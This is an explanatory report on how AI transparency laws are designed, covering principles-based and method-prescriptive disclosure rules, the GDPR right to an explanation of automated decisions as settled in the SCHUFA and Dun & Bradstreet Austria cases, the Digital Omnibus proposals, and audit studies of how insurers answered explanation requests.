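# Principles-based and method-prescriptive rules for AI transparency: how they work and what they have produced

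## What a transparency rule can fix and what it can leave open

AI transparency rules are laws that require companies and public bodies to provide information about the automated systems they build or use. The information may go to a person whom a system has judged, to a regulator or to the public. These laws apply to credit scoring, hiring software and government algorithms, and more recently to the most capable general-purpose models. *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst, 2025) covers 129 AI laws and bills from Europe, the United States and Canada, dating from July 2016 to October 2023. It found that lawmakers treated transparency as a central way of limiting harm, and it sorted the duties into six kinds: disclosures, audits, assessments, inventories of systems, human involvement in decisions, and red teaming (deliberate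 attempts to make a system misbehave). Nine in ten of the texts were American, and the review examines their wording rather than what anyone disclosed under them.

Transparency rules vary widely in how much their wording settles. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company that receives the request has to decide for itself what counts as meaningful, which could be a list of factors, a paragraph about the model, or a worked example. New York City requires employers who use certain hiring software to publish an impact ratio, which the law defines as one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group.

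Principles-based rules, such as the European duty, state the result a disclosure must achieve and let the regulated party choose the method. New York's duty is method-prescriptive, the type of rule that prescribes a metric, calculation, test or form for producing the disclosure.

### The five parts of a disclosure rule

Few real rules are entirely principles-based or entirely method-prescriptive. A disclosure rule has five parts, and a lawmaker can fix any of them while leaving the others open. The table gives invented wordings for each part.

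| Part | What it governs | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Who must disclose, and when | Every employer with more than 100 staff, each January | Any company whose system significantly affects people |
| Content | What the discloser must tell | The four factors that counted most | Relevant information about the system |
| Form | The layout | An official template with set fields | Clear and plain language |
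| Method | How the discloser computes the content | A named formula, run on last year's data | Any suitable technique |
| Checking | Who verifies the result | An independent auditor, before publication | No one in particular |

Two American chemical safety rules show how freely the parts of a rule can be combined. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a Massachusetts law that makes heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less. The law leaves the content almost entirely open, requiring an evaluation of "appropriate" technologies, procedures and training, but a state-authorised planner must certify every plan. The public never sees the plans, which the law treats as proprietary. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on accidental releases specifies much more of the content. A firm's operating procedures must cover eight listed matters,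 including initial startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections, though the firm decides what the steps should be.

A transparency rule can be detailed in one respect and vague in another, so neither word describes a whole rule well. A law can prescribe an exact formula and still produce very little disclosure if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. An official template can require the heading "How the system works" without specifying what goes beneath it. Even a fixed formula leaves choices to whoever runs it, such as which applicants to count and over what period.

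### When to settle the details

Legal economics has a standard account of when a lawmaker should work out the details in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content the lawmaker sets before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court or agency sets afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to make, but standards take more effort to apply, because each person has to predict what the adjudicator will decide and the adjudicator then has to decide it. People are also more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

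Simple arithmetic captures the trade. Suppose a detailed rule costs *F* more to write than an open one, the detail saves *s* each time somebody applies it, people apply it *n* times a year, and it stays fit for use for *T* years. Writing the detail in advance pays if

*n* × *s* × *T* > *F*.

High volume and slow change favour a fixed method, as a hypothetical example shows. If *F* were $5 million, and lenders sent a million refusal letters a year, a rule whose detail saved $10 per letter would recover *F* in six months. If AI developers published 20 model reports a year and the detail saved $10,000 per report, recovering *F* would take 25 years, and no test for AI models is likely to stay useful that long. This calculation leaves out the cost of wrong or useless disclosures, which may matter more than drafting costs.

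A fixed rule therefore covers some cases it shouldn't, misses others it should cover, and becomes outdated. With an open rule, each discloser has to guess what is required, at its own expense.

Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when the detail is supplied. The words "meaningful information" may gain a very precise meaning once courts have ruled on them, but until then every company relies on its own interpretation.

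### Principles, and firms that would rather not comply

The cost account largely leaves out firms that understand a rule and look for a way round it. That problem is central to the debate over financial regulation in Britain. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, supervised firms under eleven broad Principles for Business. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, studied the regime in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). She describes such principles as general rules that use qualitative terms, express the purpose behind the rule and mostly concern conduct, such as acting with integrity or taking reasonable care.

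The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop the misselling of financial products, adapted badly to changing markets, confused senior managers and small firms, and drew attention to the letter of the rules at the expense of their spirit. Black says that detail encourages box-ticking and "creative compliance", which means keeping to the form of a rule while escaping its substance. Critics of principles objected that firms could not predict what the regulator would punish, that the regulator could in effect make up the rule afterwards, and that firms could fall back to doing the minimum they could get away with.

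Black thinks both sides can be right about different parts of the same regime. One of the paper's seven paradoxes, which bears directly on disclosure, is that freedom of method ought to let firms innovate, but firms that don't know what enforcers will accept tend to act conservatively. A company explaining an algorithm would then probably reuse wording that has already survived a complaint, or tell people as little as its lawyers think safe. Another paradox is that principles rely heavily on firms' internal compliance systems, although research that Black cites suggests these are the least developed part of financial institutions' controls.

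Principles-based regulation is hard to make work. It needs clear goals, predictable enforcement, firms that want to do more than the minimum, and considerable trust between firms and the regulator before the regime starts. The financial crisis then tested the British version. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, wrote that the approach had "taken a severe battering" and that detailed rules "did not fare much better". The crisis is thus weak evidence for prescription, though people have used it that way. Black preferred a tiered approach, with detailed rules used to support principles in some areas and principles used to catch firms that exploit gaps between detailed rules. The FSA had always relied on detailed rules in practice, and its handbook ran to several thousand pages.

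### Rules about outcomes and rules about planning

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer instead classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the rules intervene. Technology-based rules govern the firm's actions, performance-based rules govern its results, and management-based rules govern its planning. American meat processors are subject to a management-based rule, which requires each of them to find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point, and monitor it.

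The type of rule that fits depends on the industry. If firms resemble each other and their technology is stable, a regulator can find a good method and prescribe it. If the regulator can measure results easily, it can prescribe results. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for requiring firms to plan.

How a disclosure rule fits into this scheme depends on its purpose. If the rule is meant to inform the public, Coglianese and Lazer treat information as the goal, and the regulator may mandate either the means (a precise label) or the end (that people get the information). This is nearly the same as the division between method-prescriptive and principles-based rules. If the rule is meant to make managers notice their own firm's risks, they consider it a basic form of management-based regulation.

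The usual problem with performance-based rules is measurement. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that they can work badly, and create problems of their own, when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. One such problem is that companies design products to suit the test. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) gives the example of airbags that deployed at speeds meant for an average adult man because the mandatory crash test used a dummy of that size. Regulators have since required dummies of several sizes. A compulsory published metric carries the same risk even when the law sets no pass mark, because publication gives a company a reason to improve the figure by whatever change is easiest.

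Planning rules have a different weakness. Inspectors need tight criteria to tell good planning from bad without being arbitrary, but tight criteria take away the flexibility for firms that justified the approach. Inspectors also need expertise. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 finding by the US government's audit office that food inspectors typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the plans. Some evidence favors planning rules. In one survey, about 80% of facilities under the Massachusetts toxics law reported carrying out at least some of the projects in their plans, which the law did not require. The figure is self-reported and counts small projects along with large ones.

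A planning rule can even reduce what a firm knows. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm believes that a study of its own processes has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to it. The firm will pay up to the study's expected value of $100,000. But if there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a change that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not doing the study. A duty to publish whatever one's tests reveal can discourage testing in the same way, unless the law also requires the tests.

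Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum later applied this thinking to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that fixed rules require regulators to know the right actions and outcomes in advance, and that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for that. Their example is a ban on racial variables, which does not end discrimination if a model can learn the same pattern from zip codes. They make an exception for tools with a narrow, well-defined task. An AI-assisted braking system can reasonably face the same test as any other brakes.

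The exception implies that a prescribed transparency method should work better for credit scoring or hiring software than for a general-purpose model. But Coglianese and Crum are writing about rules to prevent harm. The case against prescription is somewhat weaker for disclosure, because a badly chosen metric wastes effort and may mislead readers, whereas a bad design standard can block a safer product.

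### Five tests of meaningful disclosure

Checking any of these predictions requires a measure of success. Here, a disclosure is meaningful if the discloser has published or delivered it, if it is specific, accurate and comparable with others, and if somebody uses it.

Publication is the easiest outcome to measure. A researcher can list the parties a rule covers and count how many have published, or send requests and count how many are answered. But when companies decide privately whether the law covers them, outsiders don't know how many should have published, so they can't calculate the share that did.

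A disclosure is specific if it describes the particular decision or system it covers. One crude check is to replace the company's name with a competitor's. If the text would still work, it isn't specific. Researchers can also count the factors, figures and dates in a disclosure, or measure how much of its wording appears in other companies' disclosures.

Accuracy needs a score separate from precision, because a precise statement can be false. Someone with the raw data can check a published statistic by recalculating it. To check an explanation of a decision, someone can change the factor that the company named as decisive and see whether the system's output changes. Outsiders seldom have the access either check requires, so it matters a great deal who does the checking.

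One way to test a rule for comparability is to give two analysts the same data and the text of the rule and see whether they arrive at the same figure. Another is to try to rank the disclosers. Principles-based rules start at a disadvantage on comparability because each discloser may choose its own method. They may have an advantage on specificity, since a uniform form can leave out whatever is peculiar to a case.

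What people do after reading a disclosure reveals much more about whether they used it than page views do. A refused applicant can correct an error or appeal, a buyer can choose another product, and a regulator can open an inquiry. Even an appeal is ambiguous evidence, because the person might have appealed without the disclosure.

### Why published information goes unread

Many scholars of consumer disclosure argue that most of it fails when it reaches the people meant to use it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) traces the failure to the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of those who must disclose and, most importantly, the limited ability of recipients to use what they get. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The typical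 case is the fine print that everybody clicks through. If this is right, it hardly matters whether a rule prescribes a method or leaves it open, since nobody will read the result.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two scholars overreach and overlook many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. The disagreement is partly about who the reader is. Someone refused a mortgage has a single letter to read and a strong reason to read it, while someone clicking through terms of service has no decision that depends on them.

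Some disclosures also work when few people read them. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a guide to safety rules for hazardous industries, notes that firms may comply better because they fear unwanted attention from the public and the market. A few attentive readers can be enough to create that fear. Like Coglianese and Lazer, the guide classifies disclosure rules by purpose, and it cites Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil's book *Full Disclosure* (2007) among the works on those purposes. Whether a disclosure is "used" therefore depends on whom the lawmaker meant it for. A plain-language notice does not serve its purpose if only lawyers read it, but a technical report may if a regulator reads it closely, even when no member of the public opens it.

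### Comparing rules that differ in other ways

AI transparency regimes differ in enforcement, audience and subject as well as in the type of rule, and there are too few of them to separate the effects statistically. If lenders' refusal letters turned out to be more specific than companies' answers to data requests, for example, the cause might be a rule that prescribed their content, but it might also be a regulator with the power to fine, an applicant with money at stake, or a scoring model with few inputs.

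The financial cases show how much enforcement alone can change a rule's effects. The FSA had extensive powers of its own and the courts played a minimal part, whereas in the United States the courts were heavily involved through prosecutions and class actions. Black cites this difference as a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from one system to another. The same statutory wording could lead to candid disclosure in one country and defensive boilerplate in the other.

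Labels are also unreliable. Black reports the legal scholar David Kershaw's finding that, after the energy company Enron collapsed, British regulators escaped much of the political damage by presenting their approach as principles-based, although the relevant British and American accounting provisions were almost identical. Practice also blurs the categories over time, because regulators tend to soften hard rules and sharpen soft principles, an observation Black takes from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. In British Columbia, the securities regulator adopted principles-based supervision even though the statute containing the principles never came into force.

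Rules of the same type can also have different effects. Coglianese says performance-based rules differ in, among other things, how specific the required outcome is, how the regulator determines performance and who has to prove compliance, and he concludes that their impacts can vary widely. He adds that there is little empirical research on the strengths and weaknesses of such rules.

Some comparisons hold more of the other influences on disclosure constant. When one company discloses under two laws, its size, culture and lawyers stay the same. When a regulator adds a template and changes nothing else, the disclosures before and after are worth comparing. Comparing the parts of a single rule that the lawmaker fixed with the parts left open keeps the discloser, readers and enforcer the same. This last comparison can mislead, because lawmakers may well fix the parts that are easiest to disclose.

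## The European right to an explanation of automated decisions

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For almost seven years, companies, regulators and national courts relied on their own interpretations of that phrase. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that it gives people a right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result in their own case.

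### What triggers the duty

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require a company to disclose that automated decision-making exists and, "at least in those cases", to give meaningful information about its logic and state its significance and "envisaged consequences" for the person. The company must provide this information unprompted, whether it collected the data from the person (Article 13) or obtained it elsewhere (Article 14). Article 15 lets the person ask for it.

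The three articles refer to Article 22 for the meaning of automated decision-making. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When companies rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

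Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Recital 71, a paragraph of the law's preamble, lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards a person should have. Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, but a recital creates no obligation of its own.

The GDPR defines the scope of this rule more firmly than its other requirements, but the scope still has gaps. A company can add an employee to the end of an automated process and argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The law names the subject of an explanation but does not list what it must include. Article 12 requires the answer to be concise, intelligible, easily accessible and in plain language, but provides no template. It also sets a deadline of one month, which a company can extend by two more for complex requests. The GDPR does not prescribe a method for producing the explanation. Nobody checks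 an explanation before the company sends it, although a data protection authority can demand whatever information it needs for an investigation.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Scholars began arguing about these provisions before they took effect. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), wrote that the law would effectively let people ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision. They thought an adequate answer would at least show how the model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that a person could learn, for example, which features counted most.

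Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR required only the first. Only recital 71, which is not binding, promised an explanation of a decision already reached, and lawmakers had considered a binding version during drafting but left it out. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains the data, normally before any decision exists, so the information they require can only concern the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged" consequences, which means future ones. On this reading, people had only a right to be informed. The three warned that the law risked being "toothless" and proposed ways to strengthen it.

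Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles took the opposite view in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that the information required by Articles 13 to 15 is meaningful only if it helps a person use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system is as separate from explaining a decision as Wachter and her co-authors supposed. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who knows how it works and what data went in can explain the decision.

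If Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right, a lender could send every applicant the same paragraph about its scoring model. Their argument from timing is strong for Articles 13 and 14 but much weaker for Article 15, because a person can make an Article 15 request after being refused, when there is a decision to explain. Selbst and Powles's point about deterministic models holds for a scorecard with ten inputs, but it is less useful for a model with thousands, since no description short enough to read would let a person reconstruct the result.

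### Explaining a decision by what would have changed it

Wachter and Mittelstadt, with the computer scientist Chris Russell, then proposed a type of explanation that companies could give whatever the law turned out to require. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) recommends telling people the smallest change to their data that would have produced a different outcome. Someone refused a loan might learn that the lender would have approved it if her income had been 4,000 euros higher. The three researchers wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Companies would not have to reveal the model, which made the idea attractive where they claimed trade secrets.

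To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for altered data *x′* that make the following sum as small as possible:

*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the desired output. The first term is large when the altered data fail to produce that output, and the second is large when they differ greatly from the real data. The search raises the weight *λ* until the output is close enough to *y′*. The paper's suggested distance *d* divides the change in each input by that input's typical deviation from the median and adds up the results.

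The choice of distance measure can decide which explanation a person receives. Suppose a lender requires 600 points, an applicant has 560, and the model awards 10 points for each 1,000 euros of income and 20 for each year at the same address. She would have qualified with either 4,000 euros more income or two more years at the address. If incomes typically deviate from the median by 8,000 euros and years at an address by five, the income change has a distance of 0.5 and the address change has a distance of 0.4. The explanation cites the change with the smaller distance, which is her address. But if the lender measures deviations in a city where people move more often, and years at an address typically deviate by 2.5, the address change has a distance of 0.8 and the explanation cites her income, even though the model and her application are the same.

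A company free to choose its method can therefore choose among several true explanations, including one that cites only facts the applicant cannot change. A counterfactual may also omit factors that weighed heavily against her. Its great advantage is that anyone with access to the model can test it by entering the altered data and seeing whether the answer changes.

### SCHUFA, and who makes the decision

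The courts first had to settle whose decision the law applied to. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, sells scores to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information. If the courts had accepted that argument, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender would have had a duty it could not meet because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

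The Court of Justice rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. It held that when an agency automatically calculates the probability that a person will pay, the calculation is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. Richard de la Tour (2024) restates the holding in these terms in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as the Court's adviser in the later Austrian case.

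The ruling considerably widened the range of cases that trigger the right. Its reasoning may also apply to suppliers of scores for tenants or job applicants, though the Court ruled only on credit. The ruling also added another vague term, "draws strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score plainly draws strongly on it, but one that treats the score as one of ten considerations might not, and a scoring agency may be unable to tell which kind of lender it is supplying.

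### Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch judges have applied the duty to explain automated decisions in cases about work. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information about matching, pricing and ratings. Drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decision-making systems.

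In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. Article 22 would not apply if people had made the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the automated outcome.

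That finding narrows the gap left by the word "solely", because a company that relies on human review has to show that the reviewers could have reached a different answer, and only the company holds that evidence. The cases also show people using the right. Turki reports that the information the drivers obtained became important to their claims.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The case that settled the meaning of "meaningful information" began when a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract, costing 10 euros a month, with a customer whom the courts call CK. The company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment, and the operator relied on that rating.

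CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing anything further. It had already told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score. On 23 October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score. The court held that the company had broken the law by failing to provide meaningful information or at least adequate reasons why it couldn't. The equal weighting statement is also too generic, since any scoring company could have sent it to any customer.

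The decision in CK's favour was now final, and she asked the City Council of Vienna, the body responsible for enforcement, to enforce it. The city refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had already provided enough information, although the company had added nothing since losing the case. CK then sued the city in the Vienna Administrative Court. To enforce the 2019 decision, the court had to determine what Dun & Bradstreet must do. Neither the GDPR nor the decision specified this, so the court appointed an expert to draw up a list.

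The expert concluded that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that the company had processed to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as the limits of an age band

CK could in principle use these items to recalculate her score. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, as a check that the company had described its real procedure. According to Richard de la Tour's fuller account, the list had to cover at least 25 comparable cases without anonymisation. It would have been among the most demanding disclosures proposed under the GDPR, and it would have exposed other people's credit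 data to CK.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a way to check the explanation. The score and other information that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be trusted with 10 euros a month. The disclosed information could hardly describe that assessment. The court reasoned that if the law gave people no way to verify an explanation, companies could send incorrect ones and the right would be useless. In February 2022 it referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

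### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice began by comparing how the law's language versions express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words importance. In English and German, the term can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated these senses as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

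Article 22 lets people express a view on an automated decision and contest it, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. Mainly for this reason, the Court found in Article 15 "a genuine right to an explanation" of the decision-making mechanism and its result. A company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the system is.

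The Court's reading is close to Selbst and Powles's position. Wachter and her co-authors were right that recital 71 is not legally binding, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15, which binds companies.

The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The expert, by contrast, thought that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and the functions behind its values. The expert's list would have let a specialist reproduce the score, but the Court wanted an explanation that an ordinary customer could understand. A company could attach the formula to a plain summary, but the judgment doesn't require it to.

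The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told her how far different data would have led to a different result. This permits counterfactuals but does not require them. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a counterfactual about income alone would leave out the other inputs. A cautious company would therefore list the data it used and add one or more counterfactuals.

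The judgment is less satisfying on accuracy. People can check whether a company holds correct data about them by using their separate right to a copy of the data. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result of the real assessment, and that CK's right also covers an explanation of why that result differed from the disclosed score. Because an explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", a false one breaks the law. But the Court gave CK no direct means of detecting a false explanation, and it did not adopt the expert's proposal for comparison cases. CK had noticed the problem only because the disclosed score so obviously contradicted the refusal, and she would have missed a subtler error.

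### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's main defence had been secrecy, and Austrian law supported it. According to Richard de la Tour, Austria's Supreme Court and most legal writers regarded profiling algorithms as trade secrets. An Austrian statute generally excluded access to personal data if it would compromise a business or trade secret.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must now give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Under recital 63, trade secrets should not be grounds for refusing to provide any information at all.

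The procedure means that the company that benefits from secrecy no longer decides what stays secret. It also partly makes up for the missing check on accuracy, since an authority that has the formula and some comparison cases can find out whether the explanation is true. The drawback, which the Vienna court had already recognized, is that the person may never see the details and so can't verify anything herself. The authority also needs staff who can analyze a scoring model, and the procedure starts only after somebody has complained and persisted.

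Counterfactuals may make these conflicts rarer. A single statement about income reveals little about a model, so a company has a weaker case for withholding it than for withholding the model's formula.

### What the open standard cost and what it settled

CK's case gives some idea of the burden of pursuing an explanation. The judgment came 64 months after the 2019 decision, and the contract she wanted would have cost 640 euros over that period. Five public bodies dealt with the dispute. The Court of Justice put the case on hold for fourteen months while it decided SCHUFA and then waited to hear whether the Vienna court still needed an answer. Few people would pursue a refused phone contract that far, so most of the harm probably falls on those who received a vague reply and gave up.

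Kaplow's account of standards predicts costs of this kind until a court decides what the standard requires. The February 2025 judgment settled some questions for the whole EU. People have a right to an explanation that covers the result, a scoring agency may have to provide it, a formula alone is not enough, and a company cannot rule on its own claim of secrecy. The judgment left the method of explanation nearly as open as before. It did not specify how many factors to include, how to choose among counterfactuals or how to test whether an explanation matches the model, so two lenders could comply fully and still send explanations that nobody could compare.

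A fixed list of required disclosures in the original law would have made Vienna's refusal to enforce much harder to defend. American law went partly in that direction by requiring lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit. But the European duty also covers ride-hailing software and any other system that makes significant decisions automatically. The Austrian expert's list suited a scorecard with a formula and age bands, but would not have suited software that continually matches drivers with passengers. The strongest criticism of the European approach is that it went so long without supplementary detail for common cases such as credit. By early 2018, national regulators had issued joint guidelines advising companies to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision and to give "real, tangible examples". The guidelines were not binding, and they evidently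 did not settle the matter for Dun & Bradstreet or the city of Vienna.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case. The case therefore went back to the Vienna Administrative Court, which still had to specify what Dun & Bradstreet must send CK. It isn't clear whether that court has since ruled or whether CK has received an explanation.

### The Digital Omnibus

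The articles behind the judgment may change. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, a proposal of 19 November 2025 to simplify several digital laws, would amend the GDPR. According to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, the main change to Article 22 would let companies make fully automated decisions when these are necessary for a contract, even if the decision could be made another way.

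At present, a company's claim that it had to automate a decision is weaker if a human could have made the decision equally well. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed wording to past cases. They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case over the deactivated accounts, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary to perform its contracts with drivers. The institute represents one side of the argument, but this is a natural reading of the proposal.

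The Commission also proposed letting companies resist access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection. This may affect explanations more than the change to Article 22, because a company could refuse a request from a driver gathering evidence for an employment dispute before anyone considered what a meaningful explanation would contain.

EU data protection bodies objected to both ideas in a joint opinion of February 2026. The EDPB, the board of national regulators, and the EDPS, the supervisor of the EU's own institutions, accepted that companies need clarity about abusive requests but opposed using a person's purpose to define abuse (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also wanted to keep Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

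Member states moved part of the way towards them. The campaign group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), found that an early compromise text had apparently dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), restates the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It appears to keep the Commission's point that a company may automate a contractual decision even if a human could have made it. For access requests, the draft seems to replace the test of purpose with a requirement that the company demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

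The governments agreed on their final position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and its details may differ from the June draft. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiations only once the Parliament has adopted a position, which Rudl reported was due in February 2027. That date may slip, because the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in early December in *Digital Omnibus* that disagreement within the largest party group, the EPP, had paused the Parliament's talks.

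Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 and the Court's reading of Article 15 remain in force. The disputed amendments mainly concern when companies may automate a decision and when they may refuse a request. They would leave the required content of an explanation largely unchanged. If they make full automation easier, more people could become entitled to an explanation, provided that companies can't dismiss their requests as abusive.

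## What companies told people who used the European right

In the first years after the GDPR took effect, several groups of researchers tested the right to "meaningful information" by writing to companies as ordinary customers, or having volunteers do so, and studying the answers. These requests came before the SCHUFA judgment of 2023 and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment of 2025.

The largest test within a single industry covered 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. One customer of each insurer, usually an acquaintance of the researchers, sent it the same request, in the customer's own language, about automated decisions in setting the premium. The Swedish requests went out between December 2018 and March 2019, and the others between December 2020 and May 2021. Nobody on the team could read all five languages, so the classification of the replies depends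 on each national group's judgment.

In Germany, 12 people wrote to 11 household insurers in spring 2021. Researchers watched them search for the right address, gave them a template letter, and later went through the replies with them. In *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) analysed replies from 100 companies and public bodies operating in Germany, across many more industries. They used accounts that they and their colleagues already held, and separately surveyed 835 British consumers.

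For *The right of access in automated decision-making* (2022), Custers and Heijne asked the data protection authorities of 30 countries rather than companies. They received answers from 21, many of them incomplete. Regulators hear mostly about disputes, so their answers are weaker evidence of what companies normally send.

### Most companies replied

Of the 26 insurers in the five-country test, 24 answered. The Swedish replies took from two hours to two and a half months. Across all five countries, the letters ranged from 45 to 661 words, not counting attachments of up to 20 pages. In Germany, 10 of the 11 insurers replied. The eleventh insurer's customer phoned after two months and learned that no employee read the data protection mailbox. He then wrote to the company's main address and got no answer.

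Wulf and Seizov waited a median of 12 days for an answer, but 36 of their 100 organisations needed more than one message, including 15 that needed between four and eight. Their sample leaves out organisations that never answered, such as Facebook, so it can't be used to estimate how often companies ignore requests.

Figures on compliance with access requests in general are mixed, though most such requests ask for personal data, not an explanation. In *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb counted 121 requests connected with its own cases since 2018. It judged that 16.5% had been answered satisfactorily, and almost 30% had received no answer. Those cases probably overrepresent companies that behave badly. The Law Society Gazette's *EDPB finds barriers to rights of access to data* reports that two-thirds of national authorities rated compliance as average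 to high.

A missed GDPR deadline is easy to prove. The researchers in the five-country test were confident that three insurers had broken the law, in each case by replying late or not at all. They weren't confident that the content of any reply broke the law, however little information it gave.

### What the replies contained

The insurers mentioned the customer's address more often than any other factor. Other common items were age, living area, details of the building, past claims and how long the customer had held the policy. Most insurers listed some inputs without stating how much each counted. No reply appeared complete, and none gave an explicit counterfactual.

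The table gives an example of each main type of reply.

| Type of reply | What one insurer told its customer |
|---|---|
| The customer's own data | A Danish insurer listed details such as two residents and a hard roof, along with the exact price reductions |
| Factors and their direction | A Swedish insurer explained that being young could raise the premium and a long record without claims could lower it |
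| Denial with an explanation | A Danish insurer denied making automated decisions, then described how local burglary risk affects the price |
| Not a decision | A Finnish insurer replied that pricing is "not a decision, but an offer" |
| A human takes part | Another Finnish insurer replied that an officer joins in the calculation and makes the final decision |
| Trade secret | A Polish insurer replied that the premium follows its current tariff, whose details are secret |
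| Wrong document | A German insurer sent a consent form for advertising |

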